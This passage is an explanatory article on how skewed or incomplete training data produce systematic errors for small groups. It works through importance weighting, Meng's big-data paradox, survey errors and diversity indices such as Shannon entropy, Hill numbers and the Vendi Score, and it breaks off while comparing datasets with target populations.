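# How Incomplete and Biased Training Samples Cause Wrong AI Decisions, and What Diversity and Skewness Measures Reveal

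## How gaps in training data become wrong decisions

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, whereas a traditional program follows a rule that somebody wrote. The examples are called the training data, or training sample. Each one usually pairs recorded facts about a case with a label, which is the answer the model should give. For instance, a chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia", and a loan application might be labelled with whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its answers on these examples match the labels as closely as possible. The model is then used on cases that nobody has labelled.

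Those new cases come from the target population, which is all the people, objects or situations the model will be used on. The training sample is usually only a small part of this population, and sometimes it comes from a different one, as when a company trains a model on one hospital's patients and sells it to hospitals abroad. A sample is skewed if it holds groups in different proportions from the target population, and incomplete if some part of that population is missing entirely. These parts are usually subgroups, whose members share an attribute such as sex, skin tone, language or the make of scanner used on them.

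Unlike a model's other mistakes, those caused by gaps in the training sample repeatedly affect the same people and barely lower average accuracy, the figure developers usually report.

### Why a small group hardly counts

The reason lies in what training minimises. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the standard definition. Call the penalty for a wrong answer the loss. For n examples, each with recorded facts x and label y, training looks for the model h with the lowest

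average error = (1/n) × Σ loss(h(x), y)

Sorting the examples by group leaves this sum unchanged and makes its structure plain:

average error = Σ over groups of (share of the group in the sample × error within the group)

A group that makes up 5% of the sample has a weight of 0.05 in the overall average, so a one-point improvement for the other 95% improves that average more than an 18-point improvement for the small group.

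Take a blood marker that indicates a disease. In group A everyone with a reading above 10 has the disease. In group B healthy readings run higher, and the right cutoff is 14. Group A supplies 95% of the sample and B supplies 5%, and in each group 30% of people have readings between 10 and 14. The model has one cutoff for everybody. If the readings between 10 and 14 spread evenly, the errors are these:

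| Shared cutoff | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 30% | 1.5% |
| 11 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 8.25% |
| 12 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 14 | 30% | 0% | 28.5% |

Training settles at 10. The developer can report 98.5% accuracy, even though the model is wrong about three in ten members of group B. All of these errors are healthy people flagged as ill.

The procedure worked correctly and found the cutoff with the lowest overall error. Somewhat more data from B would not have changed the outcome. Each step up in the cutoff adds errors in proportion to A's share of the sample and removes them in proportion to B's, so the cutoff stays at 10 until B makes up more than half of the sample. At 40% B, the error for B would still be 30%, though the overall error would be 12%, which somebody might notice. Most real models are less rigid than a single cutoff, but the same trade-off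 affects them.

### A faithful miniature can still fail the minority

If the target population is also 95% A and 5% B, the sample matches it exactly, but B's error is still 30%. The common demand that training data be "representative" therefore doesn't prevent this error if the word means matching the population's proportions.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, catalogued the meanings of "representative", starting from six that the statisticians Kruskal and Mosteller identified in 1979. The word may be an unsupported claim about the data. It may mean a miniature of the population, with every group in its true proportion, or a sample that no selective force has shaped. It may also mean a typical or ideal case, or coverage, where every relevant part of the population appears, though not necessarily in proportion. Some writers use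 it as a placeholder for a sampling method that they describe later. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard added a category for synthetic data built to imitate real data and another for papers that do not address representativity.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reduced the meanings of "representative" to three measurable concepts: reflection, where the sample's distribution matches the population's; coverage of the population's different groups; and "representatives", single cases that stand for a group as its average might. Improving coverage can reduce reflection. A sample with equal numbers from a large group A and a small group B covers B far better than a sample that reflects the population, but its average no longer describes the population. Dataset builders mostly have coverage in mind. Among 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two conferences in 2021, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found coverage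 in 61% of those at NeurIPS (machine learning) and 84% of those at ICCV (computer vision), against 14% and 31% for reflection. "Representative" is more useful in its older statistical sense of reflection, where a sample's make-up matches the target population's in the respects that matter for the task.

### What reweighting can repair

If a sample's only fault is skew, an exact correction exists, at least on paper. It gives every training example a weight:

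w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training case by w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x), where p_target(x) is how common cases like x are in the target population and p_train(x) is how common they are in the training sample. A kind of case that is three times as common in the population as in the sample gets a weight of three. Averaging the weighted loss over the training distribution gives the average loss over the target population, because the averaging multiplies each term by p_train(x), which cancels the denominator of w(x). This assumes that the relationship between x and the label is the same in the sample and the population, so that only the mix of cases differs.

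In the blood-marker example, if 60% of a clinic's patients belong to group B and x includes the patient's group, each B example gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each A example gets 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. The weighted error is 18% at a cutoff of 10 and 12% at a cutoff of 14, so the trained model now uses 14. This is the better single cutoff for this clinic, but it moves the 30% error from B to A. Weighting fits the model to the right population, but it cannot make one cutoff work well for both groups.

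Reweighting also makes the result less precise. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 50 from B now carry 60% of the total weight. Survey statisticians estimate the effective size of a weighted sample as n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here the effective size is about 136. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that with more extreme weights, the model can depend on a handful of examples or even one. Kimura and Hino describe one remedy, raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the result more stable but brings back some of the original bias.

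The weights depend on a ratio that developers have to estimate from data, and the estimates get worse as the two distributions move apart. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work still assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known. Both assumptions are questionable for a group with almost no training examples.

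Importance weighting cannot correct for a group with no training examples. Where p_train(x) = 0, the ratio is undefined and there is no example to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the weighted error equals the true error when the training data cover the whole target population. When they do not, the weighted error is lower than the true error for every possible model, because it leaves out the error on the missing part. A developer who uses the method anyway therefore minimises an underestimate of the true error, with no sign that it is too low.

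Fang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a square divided into four smaller squares, containing points of two classes. The training data come only from the two squares on the left, but the target includes all four. The boundary learned on the left works on the right under one arrangement of the classes and fails completely under another. No treatment of the left-hand data can reveal whether the boundary will carry over, because that depends on the points on the right. An incomplete sample therefore requires new data, whereas calculation alone can sometimes correct a skewed one. Fang and colleagues propose collecting a few labelled examples from the missing region (one per square in the demonstration) and using them directly in training.

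### Why size is no cure

One might still hope that a big enough sample would drown the problem. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that shows why it does not:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, across the population, of the quantity being averaged. The term ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between that quantity and a score that is 1 for members of the population who are in the data and 0 for those who are not. If vaccinated people answer surveys more readily than unvaccinated people, ρ is positive and the survey's vaccination rate comes out too high.

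The error of the sample mean equals the covariance between the 0/1 score and the quantity, divided by f. A 0/1 score with mean f has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives the identity. The derivation uses only algebra and makes no assumption about probability, so the identity holds for any dataset whose recorded values are correct.

Random sampling keeps ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured, to about 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. That is small enough to stop the error from growing with the population. When people choose whether to take part, ρ depends on their behaviour, and a sample containing a fraction f of the population is worth roughly f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ² randomly chosen people. Using a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reporting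 a vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are worth a random sample of about 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's independent count of vaccinations during the pandemic. By mid-May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey, with about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In a population of 255 million adults, a correlation of only about 0.01 between being vaccinated and responding to the survey is enough to produce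 a 17-point error in a sample of 250,000. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, although its conventional margin of error was too small to see on their chart.

These errors remained after weighting. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree stayed underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The lack of education weighting does not fully explain the errors, because the Household Pulse weighted by both education and race and was still more than ten points off in late May. It could invite only households whose mobile number or email address the Census Bureau had, about 81% of those on its list. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship and rural residence also contributed. The Axios-Ipsos panel recruited by post and gave tablets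 and internet access to members who had none. Dropping the 21 people without home internet from one wave moved its estimate half a point further from the truth.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized ones, and two missed the benchmark. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys deviated significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points across all 34. In India, however, the larger survey was less accurate, as in the United States. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports an average error of 37% for a survey with a median of 25,000 responses, against 14% for one with 2,700.

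A published reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that the data defect correlation leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias, and that no single number is enough to judge whether a survey suits a purpose such as tracking trends. The objection is partly right. Bradley and colleagues computed ρ from the total error, so their figure also includes effects such as question wording and is no longer strictly a correlation. The reply is less persuasive on trends, since both large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

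Meng's paper covers population averages and leaves predictions about individuals for a sequel. But the identity also applies directly to a finished model's measured error, because that error is the average loss over the people in a test set. If the people whom the model serves badly are also less likely to be in the test set, ρ is negative and the measured error is too low, however many rows the test set has. Nobody can compute ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it has an inclusion score of 1. Computing it requires an outside benchmark, which was available for vaccination but is missing for a typical training set.

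### Which errors more data can reduce

More data does help with some errors, and the useful thing is to know which. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the error within a group into three parts:

error in a group = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction from the recorded variables would make. Bias is the error added because this type of model cannot match that best prediction. Variance is the error added by chance in sampling, since a different training sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

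More training examples reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only new variables, such as a previously unrecorded test result, reduce noise. Chen and colleagues also prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can equalize their expected errors without additional information, unless it has extra bias or variance.

In the blood-marker example, group B's 30% error rate comes entirely from bias, so ten million more rows at the same 95 to 5 ratio would not reduce it. A model with a separate cutoff for each group removes this bias. The remaining error comes from variance in B's cutoff, which depends on the number of B examples, so adding more of them helps only once the cutoffs are separate. Separate cutoffs also require a record of each person's group, which many datasets lack.

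To estimate what more data would buy, Chen and colleagues train on subsamples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

error(n) = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ remains however large n gets. One test used a census dataset of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the difference between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40%, and the curve levelled off at a difference of about 4 percentage points. More data was not projected to narrow the difference in false positives. The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of the men who did not have one and 3.3% of such women, and the projected difference with unlimited data from the same source was still about 8 points.

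Predictions of ratings from book reviews had a mean squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves suggested that targeted sampling of the less represented gender might close the gap entirely, but this is an extrapolation, and nobody had collected the data.

A third experiment shows that a group's size alone does not determine its error. The researchers used the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, though they made up only 3.4% of the sample, compared with 70.8% for White patients. A group's share of the sample determines how much it counts in training, but a small group can still be easy to predict if its outcomes follow closely from what the notes record.

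Even a sample that leaves nobody out can have the wrong labels. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used program that picked out patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In new models trained on the same patients, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

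### How samples come to have gaps

Convenience is probably the most common cause of gaps in training data. Developers use data that already exists, such as records an office kept for its own purposes or pages scraped from the internet, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that much of the data behind AI systems was collected this way. Lack of access also causes gaps, because people without a phone, a connection or a nearby clinic leave no record to collect. Gaps caused by consent are harder to notice, since people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree in the very respect being studied.

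Filtering data after collection, often for good reasons, can create gaps. The intensive-care data that Chen and colleagues used include only patients who stayed longer than 48 hours, so a model trained on them has no examples of shorter stays. Gaps also develop as data age, because populations, equipment and habits change while the sample stays the same, and a sample that once matched its target gradually stops representing it.

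Two further mechanisms can mislead a model even when each group appears to have enough cases. The first is selective labels, where the right answer exists only for cases that were examined because of an earlier decision. The second is shortcuts, where an incidental feature of the sample predicts the label.

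## Diversity and skewness indices: what they calculate

The simplest check on a training sample is to count the examples in each group and condense the counts into one number. Ecologists have long done this with species, and most of the indices that dataset auditors use come from ecology. *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) lists diversity among the basic measurements of a dataset, alongside distance and density. IBM has used several of the ecological indices to score face images.

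This section uses the same example for all the indices. A developer has 1,000 voice recordings for training a speech recogniser: 700 in English, 150 in Spanish, 100 in Hindi, 40 in Swahili and 10 in Welsh. Each language's share of the recordings, written p, is 0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively.

### Entropy and the effective number of groups

The best-known index is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

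Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 to measure uncertainty about the next symbol in a message. He wanted a quantity that changes smoothly with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and stays the same when one choice is split into two successive ones. He proved that only −Σ p log p meets these conditions, up to the choice of unit.

The term −ln p is large for rare groups (4.61 for Welsh) and small for common ones (0.36 for English). H is the average of these values, weighted by each group's share. For the recordings, H is 0.250 + 0.285 + 0.230 + 0.129 + 0.046, or about 0.94.

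With logarithms to base 2, the same entropy is 1.36 bits. This means that no scheme of yes/no questions can identify the language of a randomly drawn recording in fewer than 1.36 questions on average. Asking "English?", then "Spanish?", then "Hindi?", then "Swahili?" takes 1.5 on average.

Entropy is a poor scale for comparing datasets, though. Most people would call a community of sixteen equally common species twice as diverse as one of eight, but its entropy is only a third higher. In *Entropy and diversity*, Jost (2006) therefore converts entropy to the effective number of groups, exp(H), which is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy. For the recordings it is 2.56, so by this index the dataset is about as diverse as one with two and a half equally common languages.

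Simpson's index starts from a different question. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, took the sum of the squared shares, Σp², which is the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same group. For the recordings it is 0.524. Since this number falls as diversity rises, most users turn it round in one of two ways:

- 1 − Σp² = 0.476, the probability that two random recordings are in different languages. With five groups it cannot exceed 0.8.
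- 1/Σp² = 1.91, which is again an effective number of groups.

All three versions go by Simpson's name, so a reported "Simpson index of 0.5" means little without its formula.

The 1 − Σp² form also levels off quickly as the number of categories grows. Jost imagines one bird community in Costa Rica and another in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and no species shared. The index is 0.98 for each community and 0.99 for the two pooled. An ecologist who divides the first figure by the second gets 0.99 and might conclude that the communities are nearly identical. The effective numbers are 50 and 100, and their ratio of 0.5 is the right value for two communities with no overlap. Comparing two datasets by their raw index scores can mislead in the same way.

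### Hill numbers

Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that the number of groups, Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index belong to one family. In Jost's notation, the diversity of order q is

D(q) = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0 every group that is present contributes 1 to the sum, so D is the number of groups. At q = 2 the formula becomes 1/Σp². At q = 1 the exponent is undefined, so D is defined by its limit. The logarithm of D is ln(Σp^q)/(1−q), and its numerator and denominator both go to zero as q approaches 1. The ratio of their derivatives at q = 1 is −Σp ln p, which is H, so D approaches exp(H). As q grows without bound, D approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

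For the recordings, the family falls from 5 (q = 0) to 2.56 (q = 1), 1.91 (q = 2) and 1.43 (q = ∞), because higher orders give less weight to rare groups. Rare groups count for more than their shares below q = 1 and for less above it. The ten Welsh recordings contribute a fifth of D at order 0 and about 5% of H, but only 0.02% of Σp². Simpson's index is therefore unreliable for monitoring small groups, since a group of 1% barely affects it.

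The choice of index may matter less in practice than this suggests. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023) applied a set of indices to the age, sex and race of the people in 20 facial expression datasets. The effective number, entropy, the Simpson forms and the share of the largest group all ranked the datasets similarly. The study recommends reporting exp(H) and a separate figure for evenness.

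### Evenness

The usual evenness index, which the ecologist Evelyn Pielou proposed in 1966, divides entropy by the highest value it could have with S groups:

J = H / ln S

For the recordings J is 0.94/1.61, or 0.58. A dataset with 200 recordings in each language would score 1.

Figures in Jost's *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (2010) suggest that this index, J, depends on the number of groups, although *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* treats it as independent. In communities whose effective number of species is half the actual number, J is 0.5 with four species, 0.67 with eight, 0.75 with sixteen and 0.89 with 512. A dataset with many categories can therefore look even when half of its potential diversity is missing. Across the 20 facial-expression datasets, the evenness scores had almost no correlation with the number of groups, but those datasets all used the same short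 lists of ages and races. The problem should be worse for languages or countries, where lists run to hundreds.

### What these scores leave out

The formulas use each group's share but not its name. If the developer had 700 recordings in Welsh and 10 in English, H would still be 0.94 and every other index would also be unchanged. The five shares can be assigned to the five languages in 120 ways, all with identical scores. But a group's share affects how much its errors count in training, so these 120 datasets could produce quite different recognisers.

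The formulas also take no account of the target population. Suppose that 70% of the recogniser's users speak English, 15% Spanish, and so on down to 1% Welsh. The dataset then matches its users exactly, so its low evenness of 0.58 is correct. A dataset with perfect evenness would overstate the share of Welsh speakers twentyfold. The index cannot show whether a dataset should match its users or cover every group equally. Some audits assume one of these aims. *Biased Heritage* (2025), for example, which also studies facial-expression data, supplements these indices with a comparison against an ideal dataset in which every group is the same size.

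The most serious omission is that H and Σp² don't register groups missing from the data. Suppose many users speak Tamil but the dataset has no Tamil recordings. A group with a share of zero adds nothing to H or Σp², so neither changes. Evenness, J, depends on the choice of S. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* defines S as the number of groups present in the data, which leaves J at 0.58. If the auditor counts Tamil as a sixth group, J falls to 0.52.

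Counting only the groups present has a perverse result. Here are the scores before and after somebody deletes the ten Welsh recordings:

| Measure | All five languages | Welsh deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 5 | 4 |
| exp(H) | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| 1/Σp² | 1.91 | 1.87 |
| Evenness J | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Largest group ÷ smallest group | 70 | 17.5 |

The dataset has improved according to the last two measures, even though it no longer contains any Welsh for a recogniser to train on. The two effective numbers change in the right direction, but so little that a reader would hardly notice.

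The remedy is to fix the list of groups before looking at the data. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* does this in its summary, where it subtracts exp(H) from the number of listed groups. With six listed languages, the recordings score 6 − 2.56 = 3.44, roughly equivalent to three and a half unrepresented languages. A missing language such as Tamil affects the score only if someone thought to list it.

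Changing the list of groups can also change the score, even when the recordings stay the same. If the recordings in each language are split equally between men and women and the auditor treats these as ten groups, exp(H) doubles to 5.12. Hill considered this doubling desirable, and for a single fixed list it is. But J also rises, from 0.58 to 0.71, so an auditor who wants a higher score can get one by dividing each group evenly into smaller ones.

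Finally, these indices take no account of the labels. Imagine 1,000 photographs for training a model to recognise smiles, half of women and half of men, half smiling and half not. Both splits are perfectly even. But if 350 of the 500 smiling people are women, the model can learn that women smile. Cramér's V measures this kind of association:

V = √(χ² / (n × m))

Here χ² is the sum of (actual count − expected count)² / expected count over every combination of group and label, where the expected count is what would occur if group and label were unrelated. m is one less than the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association. In the smiling example, each of the four combinations has an expected count of 250 photographs and an actual count that differs from it by 100, so χ² is 160 and V is √(160/1,000) = 0.4.

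A dataset that does better on one of these problems can do worse on the other. The facial-expression datasets gathered from internet searches had the most balanced groups, but their groups and labels tended to be more strongly associated than in datasets made in laboratories. Laboratories usually photograph each volunteer in every expression, which keeps the label from depending on the person, but they recruit few volunteers, so the range of people is narrow.

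### The Vendi Score: similarity in place of categories

These indices require categories, but most images and sentences don't come with any. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) therefore replaces categories with a function, chosen by the user, that scores the similarity of every pair of items from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The Vendi score is again the exponential of an entropy, now calculated from the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to sum to 1.

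Three photographs are enough to show the steps. Two are of terriers and have a similarity of 0.8. The third is of a bus and has a similarity of 0 to both. The table of similarities, K, is

| | Terrier 1 | Terrier 2 | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Terrier 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Bus | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to find the eigenvalues of K. An eigenvector is a combination of items that multiplication by K only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The equal mix of the two terriers, (1, 1, 0), becomes (1.8, 1.8, 0), so its eigenvalue is 1.8. The contrast between them, (1, −1, 0), becomes (0.2, −0.2, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0.2. The bus on its own, (0, 0, 1), stays the same, so its eigenvalue is 1. Roughly, 1.8 measures what the terriers have in common and 0.2 measures how they differ.

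Dividing each value by the number of items gives 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. These add up to 1, so they can be used as the shares p in Shannon's formula. Their entropy is 0.85, and exp(0.85) is about 2.35, so the three photographs are as diverse as 2.35 completely different ones.

If the terriers had nothing in common, the score would be 3. If they were exact copies, it would be 1.89, which is exp(H) for shares of 2/3 and 1/3. The score would be below 2 because one picture would make up two thirds of the collection. In general, the Vendi Score equals the effective number of groups when the similarity function gives 1 within a group and 0 between groups. With such a function, the score for the voice recordings would again be 2.56.

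Calculating the score takes time proportional to n³ for n items, which is impractical for millions of images. The time becomes proportional to d²n, which is practical, when each item has an embedding (a list of d numbers assigned by a trained model) and similarity is the dot product of two embeddings. But the score then depends on the model that made the embeddings. If that model gives similar embeddings to all the faces from a group poorly represented in its training data, the score will understate the variety among them.

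*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi Score to every order q, as Hill did for categories. Low orders respond more to rare items. The infinite order responds most to duplicates, and the paper recommends it for detecting models that merely reproduce their training examples.

Friedman and Dieng present it as an advantage that their score needs no reference dataset. This helps when judging newly invented molecules, which may have no reference to compare with, but it is a drawback when judging whether a training sample suits its target population. The score has all the omissions of the older indices, because K includes only items that were collected.

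### Axioms for diversity measures

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three axioms that a good diversity measure should satisfy. The axioms apply to collections of a fixed size in which every pair of items has a distance.

- **Monotonicity:** if some distances grow and none shrink, diversity must rise.
- **Uniqueness:** if an item that differs from all the others gives way to a copy of one of them, diversity must fall.
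- **Continuity:** tiny changes in the distances must not make diversity jump.

None of the existing measures they examined satisfies all three. A selection:

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between items | yes | no | yes |
| Largest distance | no | no | yes |
| Smallest distance | no | no | yes |
| Share of distinct items | no | yes | no |
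| Vendi Score | no | no | yes |
| Determinant of the similarity table | no | no | yes |
| Rényi kernel entropy (based on average squared similarity) | yes | no | yes |
| Hill numbers adjusted for similarity | yes | no | yes |

The average distance between points is the most popular of these indices and has perhaps the most serious flaw. For 16 points in a square with sides of length 1, stacking four at each corner gives the highest possible average distance, 0.91, while spreading them over the whole square gives only 0.71. Selecting data to maximise the average distance will therefore collect extreme points and duplicates of them, but nothing from the middle.

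The Vendi Score has a subtler flaw, which is that it can fall when points move further apart. Mironov and Prokhorenkova place three points on a circle, with 0.6 radians between the first and second and 1.4 between the second and third, and use the cosine of the angle between two points as their similarity. Moving the third point 0.1 radians further from both of the others should raise the score, but lowers it from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens partly because cosines are negative beyond a right angle, but Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found the same failure with a similarity function that is always positive.

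Ban and colleagues also illustrate uniqueness with four points on a line, two at 0 and two at 0.5. Moving one of the points at 0.5 to 0.25 replaces a duplicate with a new value, so diversity should increase. But the move also brings that point closer to the pair at 0, and the average distance between points drops from 0.33 to 0.29. The Vendi Score also falls.

For somebody auditing a training set, the failures of monotonicity are real defects, though the ones above are small. Whether failing uniqueness is a defect is more debatable. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that if a measure satisfies both uniqueness and continuity, its score cannot depend on which items are duplicated. If all voice recordings in one language count as identical, the actual dataset must then score the same as one with 200 recordings in each language, or one with 996 in English and a single recording in each of the others.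 A measure that satisfies the axioms therefore captures coverage only in the thinnest sense, which here means which languages are present, and Mironov and Prokhorenkova do use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably. Having ten examples is very different from having two hundred when training a model, so failing the uniqueness axiom is partly what makes entropy and the Vendi Score useful for training data.

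Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms, which proves that the axioms are consistent. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast on large collections. It remained an open question whether any measure could satisfy all three axioms and still be practical to compute.

Ban and colleagues answered part of this question in October 2026. Their measure applies to points in ordinary (Euclidean) space, which includes most embeddings. It places an identical bump with a volume of 1 on every point and takes the volume that the bumps cover together, counting overlaps once. Two points at a distance r score

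1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets how far apart two points must be to count as distinct. The score is 1 for copies and approaches 2 for points far apart. The measure satisfies all three axioms for such points, and a randomised algorithm can approximate it quickly for any number of dimensions. For distances that do not come from points in space, the problem is still open.

On a line, the score is 1 plus one such fraction for every gap between neighbouring values. With σ set at ten years, a group of 21 people, one of each age from 30 to 50, scores 2.0. Adding a child of 5 and a woman of 85 raises the score to 3.6. Adding another ten thousand people aged 30 to 50 doesn't change it, because those ages are already present. New ages therefore raise the score, but a single child counts for as much as a thousand children of the same age.

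Researchers do not agree on the axioms. *PLDiv* (2026) uses an older list from ecology, which includes the requirement that the score be an effective number. The Vendi Score meets that requirement but fails monotonicity on this list too.

### Three meanings of "skew"

Reports on datasets use "skew" for at least three different quantities, and only one of them measures whether a group has its proper share.

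In statistics, skewness describes the asymmetry of a numerical variable such as age or income. It is the third standardised moment:

skewness = average of ((x − mean) / standard deviation)³

Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and magnifies the large ones, so a long tail to the right makes the skewness positive. Take five people, four aged 20 and one aged 70. The mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 20. Each 20-year-old is half a standard deviation below the mean and contributes −0.125. The 70-year-old is two standard deviations above it and contributes 8. The skewness is the average of the five contributions, 7.5/5 = 1.5. Spreadsheets usually apply a correction for small samples, which gives 2.24 for the same five people. CUNY's *Other Descriptions of Data* works through this correction.

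The sample with ages spread evenly from 30 to 50 has a mean of 40. For each person aged 33 there is one aged 47, so the cubes of their differences from the mean cancel, and the same holds for every other pair, which makes the skewness zero. Yet the sample has nobody under 30 or over 50. A sample containing only people aged 20 and 80, in equal numbers, also has zero skewness. Incomes in most countries have a long right tail, so a representative sample of incomes should have positive skewness, and a value of zero would suggest that the rich are missing.

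Skewness makes no sense for categories such as languages, because its value depends on the number assigned to each one. If an analyst codes English as 1, Spanish as 2 and so on to Welsh as 5, the recordings have a skewness of 1.8. Recoding the same data with Swahili as 1, Spanish as 2, English as 3, Hindi as 4 and Welsh as 5 gives −0.5.

In machine learning, "skewed data" more often means class imbalance, where some labels have far more examples than others. The standard statistic is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. A medical dataset with 990 healthy patients and 10 sick ones has a ratio of 99, and a model that labels everyone healthy will be 99% accurate on it. Auditors apply the same ratio to groups, and for the voice recordings it is 70. The ratio depends only on the largest and smallest groups, so the 290 recordings in Spanish, Hindi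 and Swahili could be divided in many other ways without changing it.

Some papers add their own variants. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), an audit of facial-expression datasets, uses a "Normalized Label Skewness" and rescales all its measures so that 0 means no bias and 1 means the maximum. Unlike with Pielou's evenness, a high value of its normalised entropy therefore indicates more bias.

The third meaning comes from work on search rankings. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), which describes a system for recruiters on LinkedIn, defines the skew of a group as

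skew = ln(actual share / desired share)

In one of its examples, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search, so the desired shares are 40% and 60%. The skew for men is ln(0.5), or −0.69, if they make up 20% of the top results, and +0.69 if they make up 80%. Because the measure uses a logarithm, half the desired share and double the desired share give scores of the same size with opposite signs, and a group with exactly its desired share scores zero.

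The same formula works for training data once the developer has expected shares for the target population. Suppose the recogniser's users are 50% English speakers, 20% Spanish, 10% Hindi, 10% Swahili, 5% Welsh and 5% Tamil:

| Language | Share of sample | Expected share | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70% | 50% | +0.34 |
| Spanish | 15% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Hindi | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Swahili | 4% | 10% | −0.92 |
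| Welsh | 1% | 5% | −1.61 |
| Tamil | 0% | 5% | −∞ |

Unlike the diversity indices, this table compares each group's share of the sample with its expected share. Swapping English and Welsh would therefore change the values greatly, a sample that matched its users would score zero in every row, and the missing Tamil speakers have the most extreme value possible. The developer has to get the expected shares from outside the dataset.

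## Comparing a dataset with its target population: distances, coverage and software

Once a developer has expected shares for each group, they can use one of several measures to summarize how the dataset compares with the population in a single number. Different measures can rank the same two datasets differently.

Suppose a company wants to train a watch to detect falls. It can buy 1,000 recordings, each of a different volunteer, from one of three suppliers. The first recruited volunteers at gyms, the second through an online panel, and the third on a university campus, among students and retired people attending lectures.

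| Age | Users of the watch | Gym | Online | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 40% | 60% | 42% | 50% |
| 40–59 | 30% | 25% | 31.6% | 15% |
| 60–79 | 25% | 12% | 26.3% | 33% |
| 80 and over | 5% | 3% | 0.1% | 2% |

### Four measures of distance

The representation ratio is the simplest measure, with one value for each group:

representation ratio = share of the sample / share of the population

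A value of 1 means the group's share of the sample equals its share of the target population. For people aged 80 and over, the ratio is 0.6 in the gym sample, 0.4 in the campus sample and 0.02 in the online sample. The ratio is the inverse of the importance weight, so reweighting the online sample would give its only volunteer in this age group a weight of 50.

*Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a measure with a confusingly similar name, the representation rate. It is the inverse of the imbalance ratio, so it compares groups with each other, not with a population. If the minimum rate is set at 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 people needs at least 445 of whichever sex is rarer. Across the age bands, the watch's users have a rate of 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, so a sample that matched them exactly would fall far below that minimum.

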